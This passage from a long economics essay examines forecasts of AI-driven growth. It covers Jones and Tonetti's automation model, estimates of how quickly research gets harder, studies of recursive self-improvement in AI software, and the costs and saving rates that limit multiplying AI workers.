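All this depends on knowing when firms automated each task, which no official statistics record. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to search the literature for each industry, but used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead. They asked it to list 100 to 150 essential tasks in each sector that people could in principle do and that already existed decades ago, such as installing windshields. They then asked how far firms had automated each task at different dates, and averaged the answers. The estimated automated share for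 private business as a whole rises from 33 percent in 1950 to 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023.

This is the least secure part of the study. In the paper's January version, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. If the true automation rate were half of ChatGPT's estimate, the baseline would rise to 1.1 percent and machines would have improved only 0.1 points a year faster than people. Automation would then explain hardly any growth. Jones and Tonetti also assume that firms tend to automate tasks on which human labor is expensive. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that many tasks that are hard for people, such as chess, are easy for machines, and vice versa. That seems plausible, but it cannot correct a mistaken automation rate.

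### Two simulations and three endings

Jones and Tonetti add a semi-endogenous idea production function with λ = 1 and β = 3 to forecast growth. Research uses a fixed share of output, so automation advances in research exactly as it does in production. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output funds more research.

Jones and Tonetti run the model with two sets of numbers. In one, AI continues the automation of the past 70 years. In the other, the whole economy automates the way the computer industry has, with machines improving 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. For each, they consider three possibilities for the last tasks left to people: machines eventually do everything, the human share shrinks toward zero without reaching it, or 3 percent of tasks always need people. They suggest that caring for a confused patient with dementia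 at night or rewiring a renovated building will still need people for at least several decades.

| | AI continues past automation | Every sector automates like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Human tasks automated per year at the start | 1.7% | 4% |
| Growth of income per person | 2.5% in 2075 | 6.1% in 2030, 9.6% in 2040 |
| Income compared with steady 2% growth | 13% higher in 2060 | 2.4 times as high in 2040 |
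| Ending if machines eventually do everything | Explosive, but only after 75 years or more | Infinite income around 2060 |
| Ending if the human share shrinks toward zero | Slow rise toward 19% a year | Infinite income around 2060 |
| Ending if 3% of tasks always need people | Growth falls to 0.5% a year | Growth falls to 0.5% a year |

The 0.5 percent in the last row is the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve at their tasks. They chose it by introspection, guided by the low baseline in their historical estimates. Once machines do everything else in unlimited quantities, output can grow only as fast as people improve at the remaining tasks.

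In the first column, the three paths are almost identical for 75 years. Someone who measured growth every year until the end of the century could not tell whether the economy was heading for infinite income or near stagnation. This is observational equivalence again, and it is a bigger problem here than among the older growth models. The paths differ because of tasks that firms will not try to automate for generations, so neither past growth nor growth over the next few decades can show which path the economy is on.

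The simulation in the second column starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.2 percent, but American growth did not jump that year. It makes more sense to read 2060 as about 40 years after such a jump. Jones and Tonetti treat the two columns as extremes and expect an outcome between them.

### Why β hardly matters in this model

Although the simulations use a semi-endogenous model, β has little to do with whether growth explodes. When the human share shrinks toward zero, the outcome depends on Φ, Jones and Tonetti's measure of how strongly the economy's growth feeds on itself. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1 and settles at Φ/(1−Φ) times the population growth rate if Φ is below 1.

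Φ equals the return to research, λ/β, multiplied by the effect of new ideas on the productivity of machines and people. This makes β look decisive. But nobody observes the effect of an idea directly, so Jones and Tonetti choose it to match the past. Near the economy's long-run path, the result is approximately

Φ ≈ (people's improvement + automation rate/(1−σ)) / growth of total output

This is (0.5 + 1.43 × 1.7)/3, or just under 1, with the figures for private business, and about 2 with those for the computer industry. The full formula gives 0.95 and 2.06, respectively.

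β has dropped out. If ideas get harder to find more quickly, past research must have produced fewer of them, so each one must have improved machines by more to account for the same record. The two effects cancel. Two economists who disagree about β but fit their models to the same history of automation would therefore agree about Φ. This argument has a limit, since it works only if the economy has been near its long-run path, and an economy with β close to 0 can take centuries to get there.

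σ and the automation rate do not cancel. With σ at 0.3, an automation rate of 1.75 percent instead of 1.7 would bring the approximate formula exactly to the threshold. With σ at 0.5 and the rate unchanged, Φ would be 1.3. So a small error in ChatGPT's answers could change the economy's eventual fate. The paper's own revisions show how delicate this is. In January, Jones and Tonetti found feedback strong enough for an explosion in their baseline, and in March they found it slightly too weak. The forecast for the coming decades barely moved. They expected income in 2060 to be 19 percent above the old trend in January and 13 percent above it in March.

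They revised the paper again in May 2026. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, reports that the newer version uses a σ of 0.2. Jones's slides from that month put near-term growth at 2.6 percent if automation continues at its old pace, up from 2.5 percent in the March version. In the computer-like scenario, growth reaches 13 percent by 2040 instead of 9.6 percent. The near-term forecast is therefore fairly stable, while the faster scenario remains sensitive to details.

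### Bottlenecks inside research

Research has weak links too. Jones points out that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones, one of the three economists behind the 2019 model, used cost shares as Jones and Tonetti do, but applied them to the production of ideas. He suggested that bottlenecks could limit AI's effect on growth even when it automates research.

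Suppose the tasks that AI was doing without close supervision at Anthropic in August 2026 made up 26 percent of the cost of research. If AI did those tasks infinitely fast while the human researchers kept to their old tasks, then by the formula for infinite automation, total research would rise by only 35 percent with σ at 0.5, and by 14 percent with σ at 0.3.

Bottlenecks also make the choice of growth model matter less. The table below shows how far technology would eventually rise, as a multiple of its current level. It uses the same thirtyfold increase in research effort as before, but assumes that AI does only part of the research, with σ at 0.5 and λ at 1.

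| Share of research AI can do, by cost | Increase in effective research | Technology, return of one third | Technology, return of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9-fold | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| 90% | 7.7-fold | 2.0 | 7.7 |
| 100% | 30-fold | 3.1 | 30 |

Economists who disagree about the return differ by a factor of about 1.6 when AI can do half of the research, and by a factor of nearly 10 when it can do all of it. The dispute about β therefore matters most to people who believe that AI will automate almost all research.

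In AI companies, the scarce input may be chips. An idea for a better training method is of little use until someone tests it, which takes computing power. If a company gained a million AI researchers but no more chips for experiments, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting. How much they could still achieve depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labor and computing power.

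Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated this elasticity in 2025 from data on four leading AI companies between 2014 and 2024. Their two methods give opposite answers. In the simpler one, researchers easily replace computing power, so a large AI workforce could manage with few experiments. In the other, progress depends on experiments close to the size of the largest current models, and these experiments need more computing power every year. The two inputs are then complements, and a fixed stock of chips would hold back the explosion. Four companies over ten years are too few to settle this, especially since researchers and computing power grew together for most of that time. The elasticity could also be different at a company with far more researchers than its chips could support, and the sample includes no such company.

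### Whether automation can outrun the bottlenecks

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that Jones and Tonetti's model contains little that is specific to AI. An economist could have written down its main parts ten years ago, so it is unlikely to persuade people who expect AI to be different. Coey was responding to the January version, but most of the criticisms also apply to later versions.

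One simplifying assumption is that a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks. They have always had a reason to do so, and the historical automation rate already includes the results. But that reason would get stronger as other things became cheap. Customers would spend a growing share of their income on the remaining human tasks, so a machine that could do one of them would be extremely valuable.

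Coey also objects that the model does not distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas. This is a serious gap because research and production automate together in the model, so AI that improves its own software cannot advance faster than the rest of the economy. Jones and Tonetti therefore cannot say what would happen if AI took over research while people still did production, and their finding that β cancels out does not carry over to that case. The cancellation also relies on history, and Coey, like Trammell and Korinek, suggests that AI could lower β and raise λ.

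Another suggestion is to add digital workers as a separate input. This would change less than it seems, because machines in the model can already replace people completely at a task, and investment already produces more of them. Digital workers would speed up growth only if they learned the remaining human tasks faster than earlier machines did. Coey adds that people may use AI as a tool for bottleneck tasks instead of handing them over. A nurse with a good AI assistant could look after more patients, whereas in the model better machines don't make people more productive at the tasks they still perform. Coey admits that suggesting such extensions is much easier than building them, and has not calculated how much difference they would make.

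Bayesian Investor accepts most of the model but rejects its pace, arguing that σ stops mattering once people are no longer the weak link. Bayesian Investor expects robots that can do general work as well as a typical person around 2030, and growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. The claim about σ follows from Jones and Tonetti's own equations, in which growth explodes however low σ is once machines can do every task. The 2030 date is much less certain because it rests largely on measurements by the research organization METR, which show AI completing longer and longer tasks, and on the belief that physical work will follow the same pattern. METR's tasks are done on computers, while physical work also requires robots with hands and batteries, and factories to build them.

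Davidson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about bottlenecks with a different model. Even with tasks that hold back the rest, growth in their model becomes explosive if automation advances fast enough. Suppose, for example, that people do a fifth of all tasks and machines do the others in abundance. If firms automate half of the human tasks, twice as many people can work on each of those that remain, and output rises 2.7-fold when σ is 0.3. If firms automate 2 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, each halving takes 35 years and growth stays steady. But if each halving takes half as long as the one before (35 years, then 17.5, then about 9), infinitely many halvings fit into 70 years, and output in the equations becomes infinite.

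Output would rise 2.4-fold with each halving if σ were 0.2, and fourfold if it were 0.5, but the explosion would come after 70 years in either case. If each halving didn't take less time than the last, no value of σ below 1 would produce an explosion.

Past automation gives little reason to expect future halvings to take less time. The automation rate in private business has been roughly stable since 1950 and has slowed slightly since 2000. Jones also cites self-driving cars, which finished a desert race in 2005 but still do only a small part of the world's driving. But ChatGPT's estimates show automation in software speeding up considerably, and Jones and Tonetti's data end in 2023 at the latest, before AI systems could do much research.

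The pace of automation also depends on how quickly research gets harder. If each machine that can do another human task takes much more effort to invent than the last, the halvings will not keep getting faster, even with millions of AI researchers at work. So β still affects whether automation outpaces the bottlenecks, because it affects how soon machines can do the last human tasks.

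## How quickly research gets harder: the evidence

Economists can't observe β directly, so they infer it by comparing how fast a technology has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. Their estimates of the return to research range from about 0.25 for the American economy as a whole to about 5 for computer chips. Most estimates for AI software are around 1, close to the threshold at which automating software research alone would make growth explosive. Errors that wouldn't matter further from the threshold can therefore change the forecast.

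### From two growth rates to a return

When growth is steady, the return to research, λ/β, equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. American total factor productivity grew by 1.41 percent a year from 1948 to 2014 and research effort by 5.15 percent, which gives a return of 0.27.

Dividing the two growth rates does not give λ and β separately. A model with λ = 1 and β = 3.7 produces the same pair of growth rates as one with λ = 0.5 and β = 1.85. More elaborate statistics help little, because research effort and technology have risen almost together. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, put the correlation between the two American series at 0.974. They calculate that 67 years of such data contain about as much information on the separate exponents as three unrelated observations would. Whether a feedback loop explodes depends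 on the ratio λ/β, which is less sensitive to the assumed value of λ. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sets λ at 0.75 instead of 1 and lowers β for the American economy from 3.1 to 2.4, which changes the ratio only from 0.32 to 0.31.

The method also assumes that growth has been steady for a long time. Suppose the true return is 0.5, with λ = 1 and β = 2, and that effort has always grown by 4 percent a year and technology by 2 percent. Effort then grows by 8 percent a year for a decade. Technology growth rises only gradually, averaging 2.4 percent a year over the decade. Dividing 2.4 by 8 gives an estimated return of 0.3, which is below the true value.

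Simple estimates of the return to research can also be too high. Stockfish is a free chess program whose contributors test proposed changes by having versions of it play each other. Between 2013 and 2024, the number of tests per day grew by 23 percent a year, and the program's efficiency (how little computing it needs to play at a given strength) grew by 55 percent a year. Dividing the second rate by the first gives a return of 2.4. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the whole idea production function to the daily record, they got 0.83, about a third as much. At that return, 23 percent growth in testing can sustain only 19 percent growth in efficiency, so the rest must have come from using up easy early improvements or from luck, such as the sudden jump after a switch to neural networks in 2020. AI is also a young field that has had sudden jumps, so simple estimates of its returns may be too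 high as well.

### The whole economy and the chip industry

The usual estimate of β for the American economy as a whole is 3.1, with λ set to 1. It comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). They measure research effort by dividing research spending by scientists' wages, so money spent on instruments counts as the number of scientists it could have hired. The OECD notes that readers often miss this and think that Bloom and colleagues expect a fixed number of scientists to deliver constant percentage growth.

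Their best-known example is the computer chip. Doubling chip density about every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Density doubled more than 20 times over that period, so each doubling made the next one only about 15 percent harder. People often cite the growth in researchers as proof that research is stalling, but for a forecast it implies nearly the opposite. In the economy as a whole, with β at 3.1, each doubling of technology makes further progress almost nine times as hard. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but the return is about 5 for chips and about a third for the economy.

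A return of 5 is probably too high for a world with AI chip designers, because it describes what happens when every input to research grows, including equipment. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, assume that human thinking makes up 60 percent of those inputs, which reduces the return to 3. They then double it because better chips also make it possible to train more capable AI, and lower it to about 4 because the easiest improvements are gone. These are guesses in what they call a rough research note. But the return stays well above 1 at every step, and it would take a large error or a physical limit on chips to bring it below 1.

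The economy-wide figure has deeper problems. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light, but they could not add up the research behind it, which included work on generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. Every other case has the same problem to some degree. A narrow count of researchers in a new field starts near zero and grows very fast, which makes the return to research look low. A count that omits relevant research in growing neighboring fields can make the return look high.

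Technology is as hard to measure as effort. Economists calculate total factor productivity as the output growth left over after accounting for inputs, so errors in their other figures affect it too. For China between 1978 and 2004, official output figures imply productivity growth of 3.6 percent a year, while another well-known series implies almost none. Depending on the series, an economist using the same count of Chinese researchers could find a substantial return to research or almost none.

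Erdil and colleagues also tested whether the American data show that research effort matters. Their best estimate of the return is 0.25, close to the original, but they could not rule out that λ is zero, which would mean research effort has no effect on productivity. In 6 of 100 resampled versions of the data, the estimate implied that more research slowed progress. They conclude that anyone who believes growth in the number of researchers drove American productivity must have other reasons. They are right, but the test is weak evidence against Bloom and colleagues, because the two series move so little independently of each other that it could easily have missed a strong effect.

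Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, make a more substantial objection. Bloom and colleagues infer the difficulty of ideas from weak growth, but growth also depends on regulation, competition and much else. Fort and colleagues therefore split the chain in two, asking first whether research still produces ideas and then whether ideas still produce growth. Using census records of American firms from 1977 to 2021, with patents standing in for ideas, they find that:

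- Patents per dollar of research, adjusted for inflation, rose.
- A firm that increased its research spending by 10 percent got about 2.6 percent more patents in the late 1970s and 4.8 percent more in the 2010s.
- Firms whose patents grew faster also saw faster growth in sales per worker, and this link did not weaken.
- Growth that patents do not explain fell, especially after 2002.

If every patent added the same amount to technology, these results would imply a β below 1. With λ at 1, new ideas per unit of research are proportional to A^(1−β), which rises over time only in that case. The return would then be above 1 instead of one third.

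I would not go that far on this evidence, and neither do they.

 

Patents cover only some ideas, and a patent on a minor software feature may add less to technology than one on the transistor did. Fort and colleagues also suggest that growth may have weakened because firms now learn less from one another's ideas. For a forecast, that would have the same effect as ideas getting harder to find, because a given research effort would raise the economy's technology by less. Their results are a good reason to treat 3.1 as an upper estimate of β, but they do not provide another estimate to use instead.

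### Tests between the families

A β of 3.1 also assumes the semi-endogenous model. If second-generation models are right, economy-wide data will show research getting harder even when it has not become harder in any single product line. Evidence on particular products is therefore very useful. Chips are a narrow line, and the effort needed for each doubling still rose 18-fold. A defender of second-generation models could reply that chip research has split into many lines, but if lines can be divided finely enough, no evidence could count against the theory.

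Other economists have tested the two families on national data. The equation in Herzer's review of these tests shows the reasoning behind them. Productivity growth has had no strong upward trend, so whatever explains it should have none either. In second-generation models (often called Schumpeterian), the explanation is research effort per product line, R/Q. In semi-endogenous models, it is research effort relative to difficulty, R^λ/A^β. The economists check which of these ratios has stayed stable over decades while its numerator and denominator kept growing.

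Most tests favor second-generation, or fully endogenous, growth models over semi-endogenous ones. Joonkyung Ha and Peter Howitt (2007) found that the growth of American research effort had slowed considerably since the 1950s without a matching slowdown in productivity growth. Jakob Madsen (2008) reached the same conclusion using a century of data on OECD countries, although the support was weaker in comparisons between countries than over time. Ang and Madsen (2009) studied six fast-growing Asian economies between 1953 and 2006 and found strong support for second-generation models but only limited support for semi-endogenous ones. Saunoris (2013) repeated the earlier tests on data from 1960 to 2007 and also favored second-generation models. Peter Kruse-Andersen, however, found that American data from 1953 to 2014 favored semi-endogenous models over fully endogenous ones.

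The number of papers is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence, because the papers share methods, data and in two cases an author. A larger problem is that nobody has counted product lines, so economists use a substitute such as total output, employment or the number of patents, and the choice can determine the result. If the number of product lines grows with output, the relevant ratio is research spending as a share of GDP, which has been fairly stable. If it grows with employment, the relevant ratio is the share of workers doing research, which has been rising.

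None of these tests covers conditions like those AI would create. In all of them, people did the research, and effort and product lines grew together by a few percent a year. A sudden thirtyfold increase in AI researchers would leave the number of product lines almost unchanged at first. Even if R/Q was stable in the past, we can't infer from that how quickly new lines would appear, or how much faster discovery within each line would become in the meantime. Chan and colleagues make a similar point about the idea production function, which economists have checked only against growth of a few percent a year. Software is the closest thing to a precedent, because both effort and technology have grown much faster there.

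### Returns in software

Besides chess, Erdil and colleagues estimated returns for four kinds of software. They included SAT solvers, which check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, and linear programming, which finds the best plan, such as the cheapest delivery schedule, under a set of constraints.

| Field | Progress in efficiency | Return to research | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
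| Chess (Stockfish) | 55% a year | 0.83 | about 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Computer vision | doubles every 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | doubles every 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | doubles every 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | doubles every 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

Only the chess estimate uses a detailed record. For the other fields, Erdil and colleagues had a single average rate of progress and a count of people who had published on the subject. The SAT figure is especially weak because its doubling time combines the usual two-year doubling for hardware with a remark that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. The central estimates of λ in these four fields lie between 1.3 and 2.1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of discovery. More likely,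 the data were not enough to separate λ from β.

These estimates predate most of the progress in language models, the kind of AI that laboratories now use for research. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, added an estimate for language models, using papers on language processing to measure research effort. Their central estimate was about 1.9, with a 90 percent range of 1.1 to 3.2. Of the three AI fields they studied, only this one has a range entirely above 1.

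They then tried a second measure of effort, based on OpenAI's staff and computing power since late 2022. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and computing power 3.7-fold, while the efficiency of training language models tripled. Computing power accounts for about two thirds of research spending, so with logarithmic growth rates the return is

1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

The same technology therefore has a return of 1.9 or just under 1, depending on whether one measures research effort by papers or by a company's resources. Both measures leave out relevant research. Language models borrowed important techniques from computer vision, and OpenAI learns from academic research, where staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly. Including academia would lower the measured growth of effort and raise the return.

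A larger correction lowers the estimates. They all come from years in which computing power grew very quickly, but the feedback starts with a growing number of AI researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips. If labor accounts for a third of research input and σ is 1, only a third of the return remains. That puts every one of Ho and Whitfill's estimates below 1, including the 1.9 for language models. The reduction would be smaller if researchers could easily make do with fewer experiments, but *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) reports conflicting results on whether they can. Some past improvements may also have worked only because computing power was growing. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones.

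Chan and colleagues also list reasons why the return could be higher. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, such as teaching it to use tools. They also treat a better AI system as if it were more copies of the old one, although a very large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace a single brilliant one. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill cite an estimate of 1.2 for the return, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, which allows for both greater capability and limited computing power. They conclude that software progress has about an even chance of accelerating by itself.

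### Whether current systems are good enough

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* whether AI systems already help researchers enough for progress to speed up without more people or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score.

Across models, multiplying training compute by about 2.7 (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale) raises the score by roughly 6.5 points. Better algorithms have the same effect as more computing power, so raising the score by one point requires a gain in algorithmic efficiency of about 1/6.5, or 15 percent. If the return to research is about 1, that gain takes 15 percent more research effort. For the feedback to sustain itself, each extra point must therefore make researchers at least 15 percent more productive. In an example from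 Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by 15 percent.

They then estimate the actual gain from the previous two years of progress. Even if AI had made researchers four times as productive, which they think is very likely an overestimate, the gain would be only 9 percent per point, so that figure is closer to a ceiling than to a best guess. For the gain to reach 15 percent per point over the same period, AI would have had to make researchers about ten times as productive.

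This is good evidence that the feedback was not yet self-sustaining, but weaker evidence about the next few years. It averages over two years, and for most of that time AI could do little research alone, so it largely misses the jump in automation at Anthropic between March and August 2026. Further automation also becomes more valuable as less human work remains. With σ at 0.5 and very fast AI, automating another tenth of research raises total research by 14 percent if AI already does a fifth of the work, and doubles total research if AI already does four fifths. Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

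The threshold also depends on the return to research. By the same arithmetic, it would be 8 percent at Ho and Whitfill's return of 1.9 for language models, and 19 percent at a return of 0.8. The first is below the 9 percent ceiling and the second is far above it, so the uncertainty about β still matters.

### More copies or better ones

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, divides the return to software research into a return to efficiency research and a return to capability research. Efficiency research lets the same chips run more AI workers, and capability research lets AI do tasks that only people could do before. Since research needs both kinds of progress, an intelligence explosion requires both returns to be above 1. If only efficiency improves quickly, millions of AI workers wait for people to finish the remaining human tasks, while fast progress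 in capability alone leaves too few AI workers, even though AI can do nearly everything.

Tadepalli ran many simulations, drawing the uncertain quantities at random each time.

| | Best-guess inputs | Median of simulations | 95% range | Share above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency return | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability return | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |

Both returns were above 1 in 49 percent of the simulations. Efficiency alone fell short in 37 percent, capability alone in 7 percent, and both in 7 percent. The best guesses for the two returns both point to an explosion, yet the lower of the two is below 1 in the typical simulation. This is because an explosion requires both returns to exceed 1, which is less likely than either one doing so. The 49 percent reflects uncertainty about the inputs, assuming the model is right, and a mistake in the model could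 change it substantially.

The efficiency return was lower than the capability return in 80 percent of the simulations. This is surprising given the work on bottlenecks, in which the last human tasks hold everything back. The result depends on an estimate that each doubling of all research done so far cuts the share of tasks only people can do by a factor of about 2.5. If the last tasks are much harder to automate than the earlier ones, that pace will not continue and capability could become the bottleneck. The efficiency return depends less on extrapolation, but at 1.07 it is so close to the threshold of 1 that even a small correction for limited computing power would bring it below.

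The two studies differ mainly because they answer different questions. Cunningham and colleagues compare the help researchers now get from AI with the help they would need for an explosion, and find a shortfall. Tadepalli asks whether returns are high enough for the feedback to accelerate as AI takes over more of the work, and finds roughly even odds. An explosion could therefore be impossible with the systems of mid-2026 and still follow a few years later. The studies also measure capability differently. In Cunningham and colleagues' study, a higher test score strengthens the feedback only as far as it makes researchers more productive, while Tadepalli's measure tracks the tasks that humans still do.

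### The missing measurements

Much of the disagreement is about facts that AI companies know or could find out but do not publish. The most important is how they divide research spending among people, computing power for experiments, and computing power for AI systems that do research. Chan and colleagues, drawing on Cunningham and colleagues, say this breakdown is needed to estimate the return. It would help show how much past progress depended on growing computing power, and so whether the return falls from 1.9 to 0.6 when the stock of chips is fixed.

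Chan and colleagues also want companies to report what fraction of research contributions AI makes and how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient. Regular efficiency figures would replace the single average growth rate behind most of the software estimates. A record of which tasks still needed people with each new model would do the same for Tadepalli's capability return. Applying Cunningham and colleagues' threshold also requires knowing how much each new model raises research productivity, which a company could measure by giving some teams the model a few weeks before others.

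Some companies voluntarily publish a few of these indicators, but coverage is uneven. According to Chan and colleagues, existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover the use of AI in a company's own research or don't specify which indicators to report. They recommend that companies send standardized reports to governments and outside auditors. Among other things, these would cover how much research is slowed by experiments and training runs, which can take three months or more.

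Better records would still cover a period in which people, chips and AI all improved together, which makes their effects hard to separate, so Ho and Whitfill propose experiments. A company could give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measure how much less those with smaller budgets discover. It could also test whether algorithms that work in small training runs keep their advantage in large ones, which would show whether small experiments can replace large ones. A third set could measure the gains from better algorithms separately from those from better training data, since an AI workforce might find new algorithms much faster than it could obtain new data. Testing an algorithm at the largest scale takes as much computing power as training a leading model, so only a handful of companies could run the most informative of these experiments.

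## What limits the multiplication of AI workers: cost, saving, resources and regulation

An AI worker needs chips, a building to house them and electricity to run them. Forecasts of explosive growth assume that firms can accumulate AI labor, buying more whenever output rises. Once AI can do every job, that assumption matters more than any estimate of β. How fast AI workers could multiply depends on the cost of each one and the share of output that the economy invests. Shortages of land and energy could slow their growth, as could government regulation.

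### What one more worker costs

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, examine a model with no technological progress. It has no idea production function, so economists who disagree about β can all use it. Output depends on workers (human or AI) with an exponent of 0.7 and on other capital with an exponent of 0.3. The economy invests a share s of its output and puts 70 percent of that investment into AI workers, the split that makes growth fastest. The growth rate is then s times the yearly output that each invested dollar adds.

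That extra output depends on c, the cost of an AI worker who does as much as an average American employee. Using figures for the American economy in 2019, Erdil and Besiroglu find that growth exceeds 30 percent a year if

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

They call growth above 30 percent explosive, although the growth rate in this model is constant. They put c at about $15,000, and explosive growth then requires s to be about 0.2, in line with saving rates in Western countries. Each dollar invested would add $1.50 a year to output, so an AI worker would pay for itself in eight months. On the same figures, an extra dollar of ordinary machinery adds only about 9 cents a year, because no new worker comes with it.

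The $15,000 figure rests on Joseph Carlsmith's best guess that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations per second. Erdil and Besiroglu assumed that AI software would be as efficient as the brain and would run at 40 percent of top speed on Nvidia's H100, the leading chip of 2023, which then cost about $30,000.

According to Epoch AI, the average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought 2.5 times as much computing power as in early 2023. But recalculating with the newer figures gives about $14,000 per worker, only slightly less than before, because Erdil and Besiroglu assumed the H100 was about twice as fast as Epoch AI's data imply.

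Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* also notes that chip prices leave out the substantial cost of servers and buildings. A data center that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, cost $35 billion and has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. That comes to $50,000 per H100 and $63,000 per AI worker.

| What the cost covers | Cost per AI worker | Saving rate needed for 30% growth | Growth if s is 0.2 |
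|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate | $15,000 | 20% | 30% |
| Chips only, at late 2025 prices | $14,000 | 19% | 31% |
| The whole data center | $63,000 | 54% | 11% |
| Chips only, if the brain does 10^16 operations per second | $143,000 | 97% | 6% |
| The whole data center, adjusted for working hours | $13,000 | 18% | 33% |

The last row corrects an assumption that makes AI workers look too expensive. In the other rows, a system that runs day and night counts as one worker, but an employee works only about 1,800 of the year's 8,760 hours. If there were enough useful work at night, one such system would replace almost five people. This correction almost exactly cancels the cost of the building, so the original estimate of $15,000 still looks reasonable, though partly by luck.

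The estimate of the brain's computing power is far less certain than the price of chips. Carlsmith's higher figure of 10^16 would make 30 percent growth practically impossible at current prices, but perhaps not for long. The computing power that a dollar buys has grown by about 49 percent a year since 2023, and at that pace it would rise tenfold in less than six years. AI software could also need much less computing power than a brain, or much more.

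### What the estimate leaves out

For physical work, AI also needs robots, which Erdil and Besiroglu left out of c. They say an industrial welding robot costs around $100,000. Jones and Tonetti attribute half of labor income to cognitive work. If each worker in the other half of the AI workforce needed one such robot, the average cost per worker would rise from $15,000 to $65,000 and the required saving rate from 20 to 56 percent. Mass production would probably make robots cheaper, and robots can also work at night. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* looks at which components would run out first. It mostly sets aside robots that build more robots, which would become crucial, but only once many capable robots existed.

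The formula also leaves out depreciation. If all capital lost 30 percent of its value each year, the required saving rate would double to 40 percent, which some East Asian countries have reached. But 30 percent is probably too high. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that companies typically stop training their most advanced models on a chip about four years after its release, but the chip remains widely used for other work.

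Investment also takes time to become usable capital. In Erdil and Besiroglu's equations, an average delay of two years reduces growth from 30 percent to 21 percent, and getting back to 30 percent would take a saving rate of 32 percent. The loss of growth therefore seems too large to call minor, as they do.

The price of AI workers would also rise if everyone tried to buy them at once. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the leading AI chips, three companies make most of the fast memory inside them, and a single Dutch company makes the most complex machines for producing them. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), found that the boom in data centers had already pushed up memory prices. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the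 capacity to supply it. New factories would eventually ease the shortage, but in the first few years the supply of chips could limit growth more than saving does.

Another objection is that it is unclear what all this output would consist of. When the human population doubles, output can double without anyone consuming more than before. AI workers are not consumers, so output could grow a hundredfold only if the existing population consumed a hundred times as much, perhaps without any new products. Erdil and Besiroglu grant that this makes explosive growth harder if AI cannot speed up research. But they point out that giving everyone the living standard of a country's richest residents would multiply output many times over without new technology. That leaves enough room for a decade or two of very fast growth, but not for unlimited growth.

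### Would people save enough?

Saving rates could rise or fall once AI does most of the work. Trammell and Korinek note that people who live mainly off investments save more than people who live off wages, so saving could rise as income shifts from workers to owners. Other economists have studied the case in which most capital belongs to retirees, who spend it. People who expect to be much richer soon also have less reason to save today.

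Trammell and Korinek nevertheless conclude that saving is very unlikely to fall fast enough to prevent acceleration when machines do all the work and keep improving. The standard theory of saving implies that

growth of consumption = (interest rate − impatience) / η

where η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Suppose η is 2 and people discount the future by 2 percent a year. At an interest rate of 20 percent, they plan for their consumption to grow by 9 percent a year. If better machines push the interest rate up to 40 percent, they plan for 19 percent. They can follow such a plan only by leaving enough of their income invested, so consumption accelerates along with the return on machines. The argument fails only if η rises without limit, which would mean that people eventually become so rich that they hardly want anything more.

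Trammell and Korinek's argument rules out a collapse in saving but does not guarantee any particular saving rate. With a steady interest rate of 20 percent, people invest 45 percent of output if η is 2 and 18 percent if η is 5. Both saving rates are consistent with the argument, but at the $63,000 price from the table, growth would be about 25 percent in the first case and 10 percent in the second.

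### Why expensive machines eventually pay

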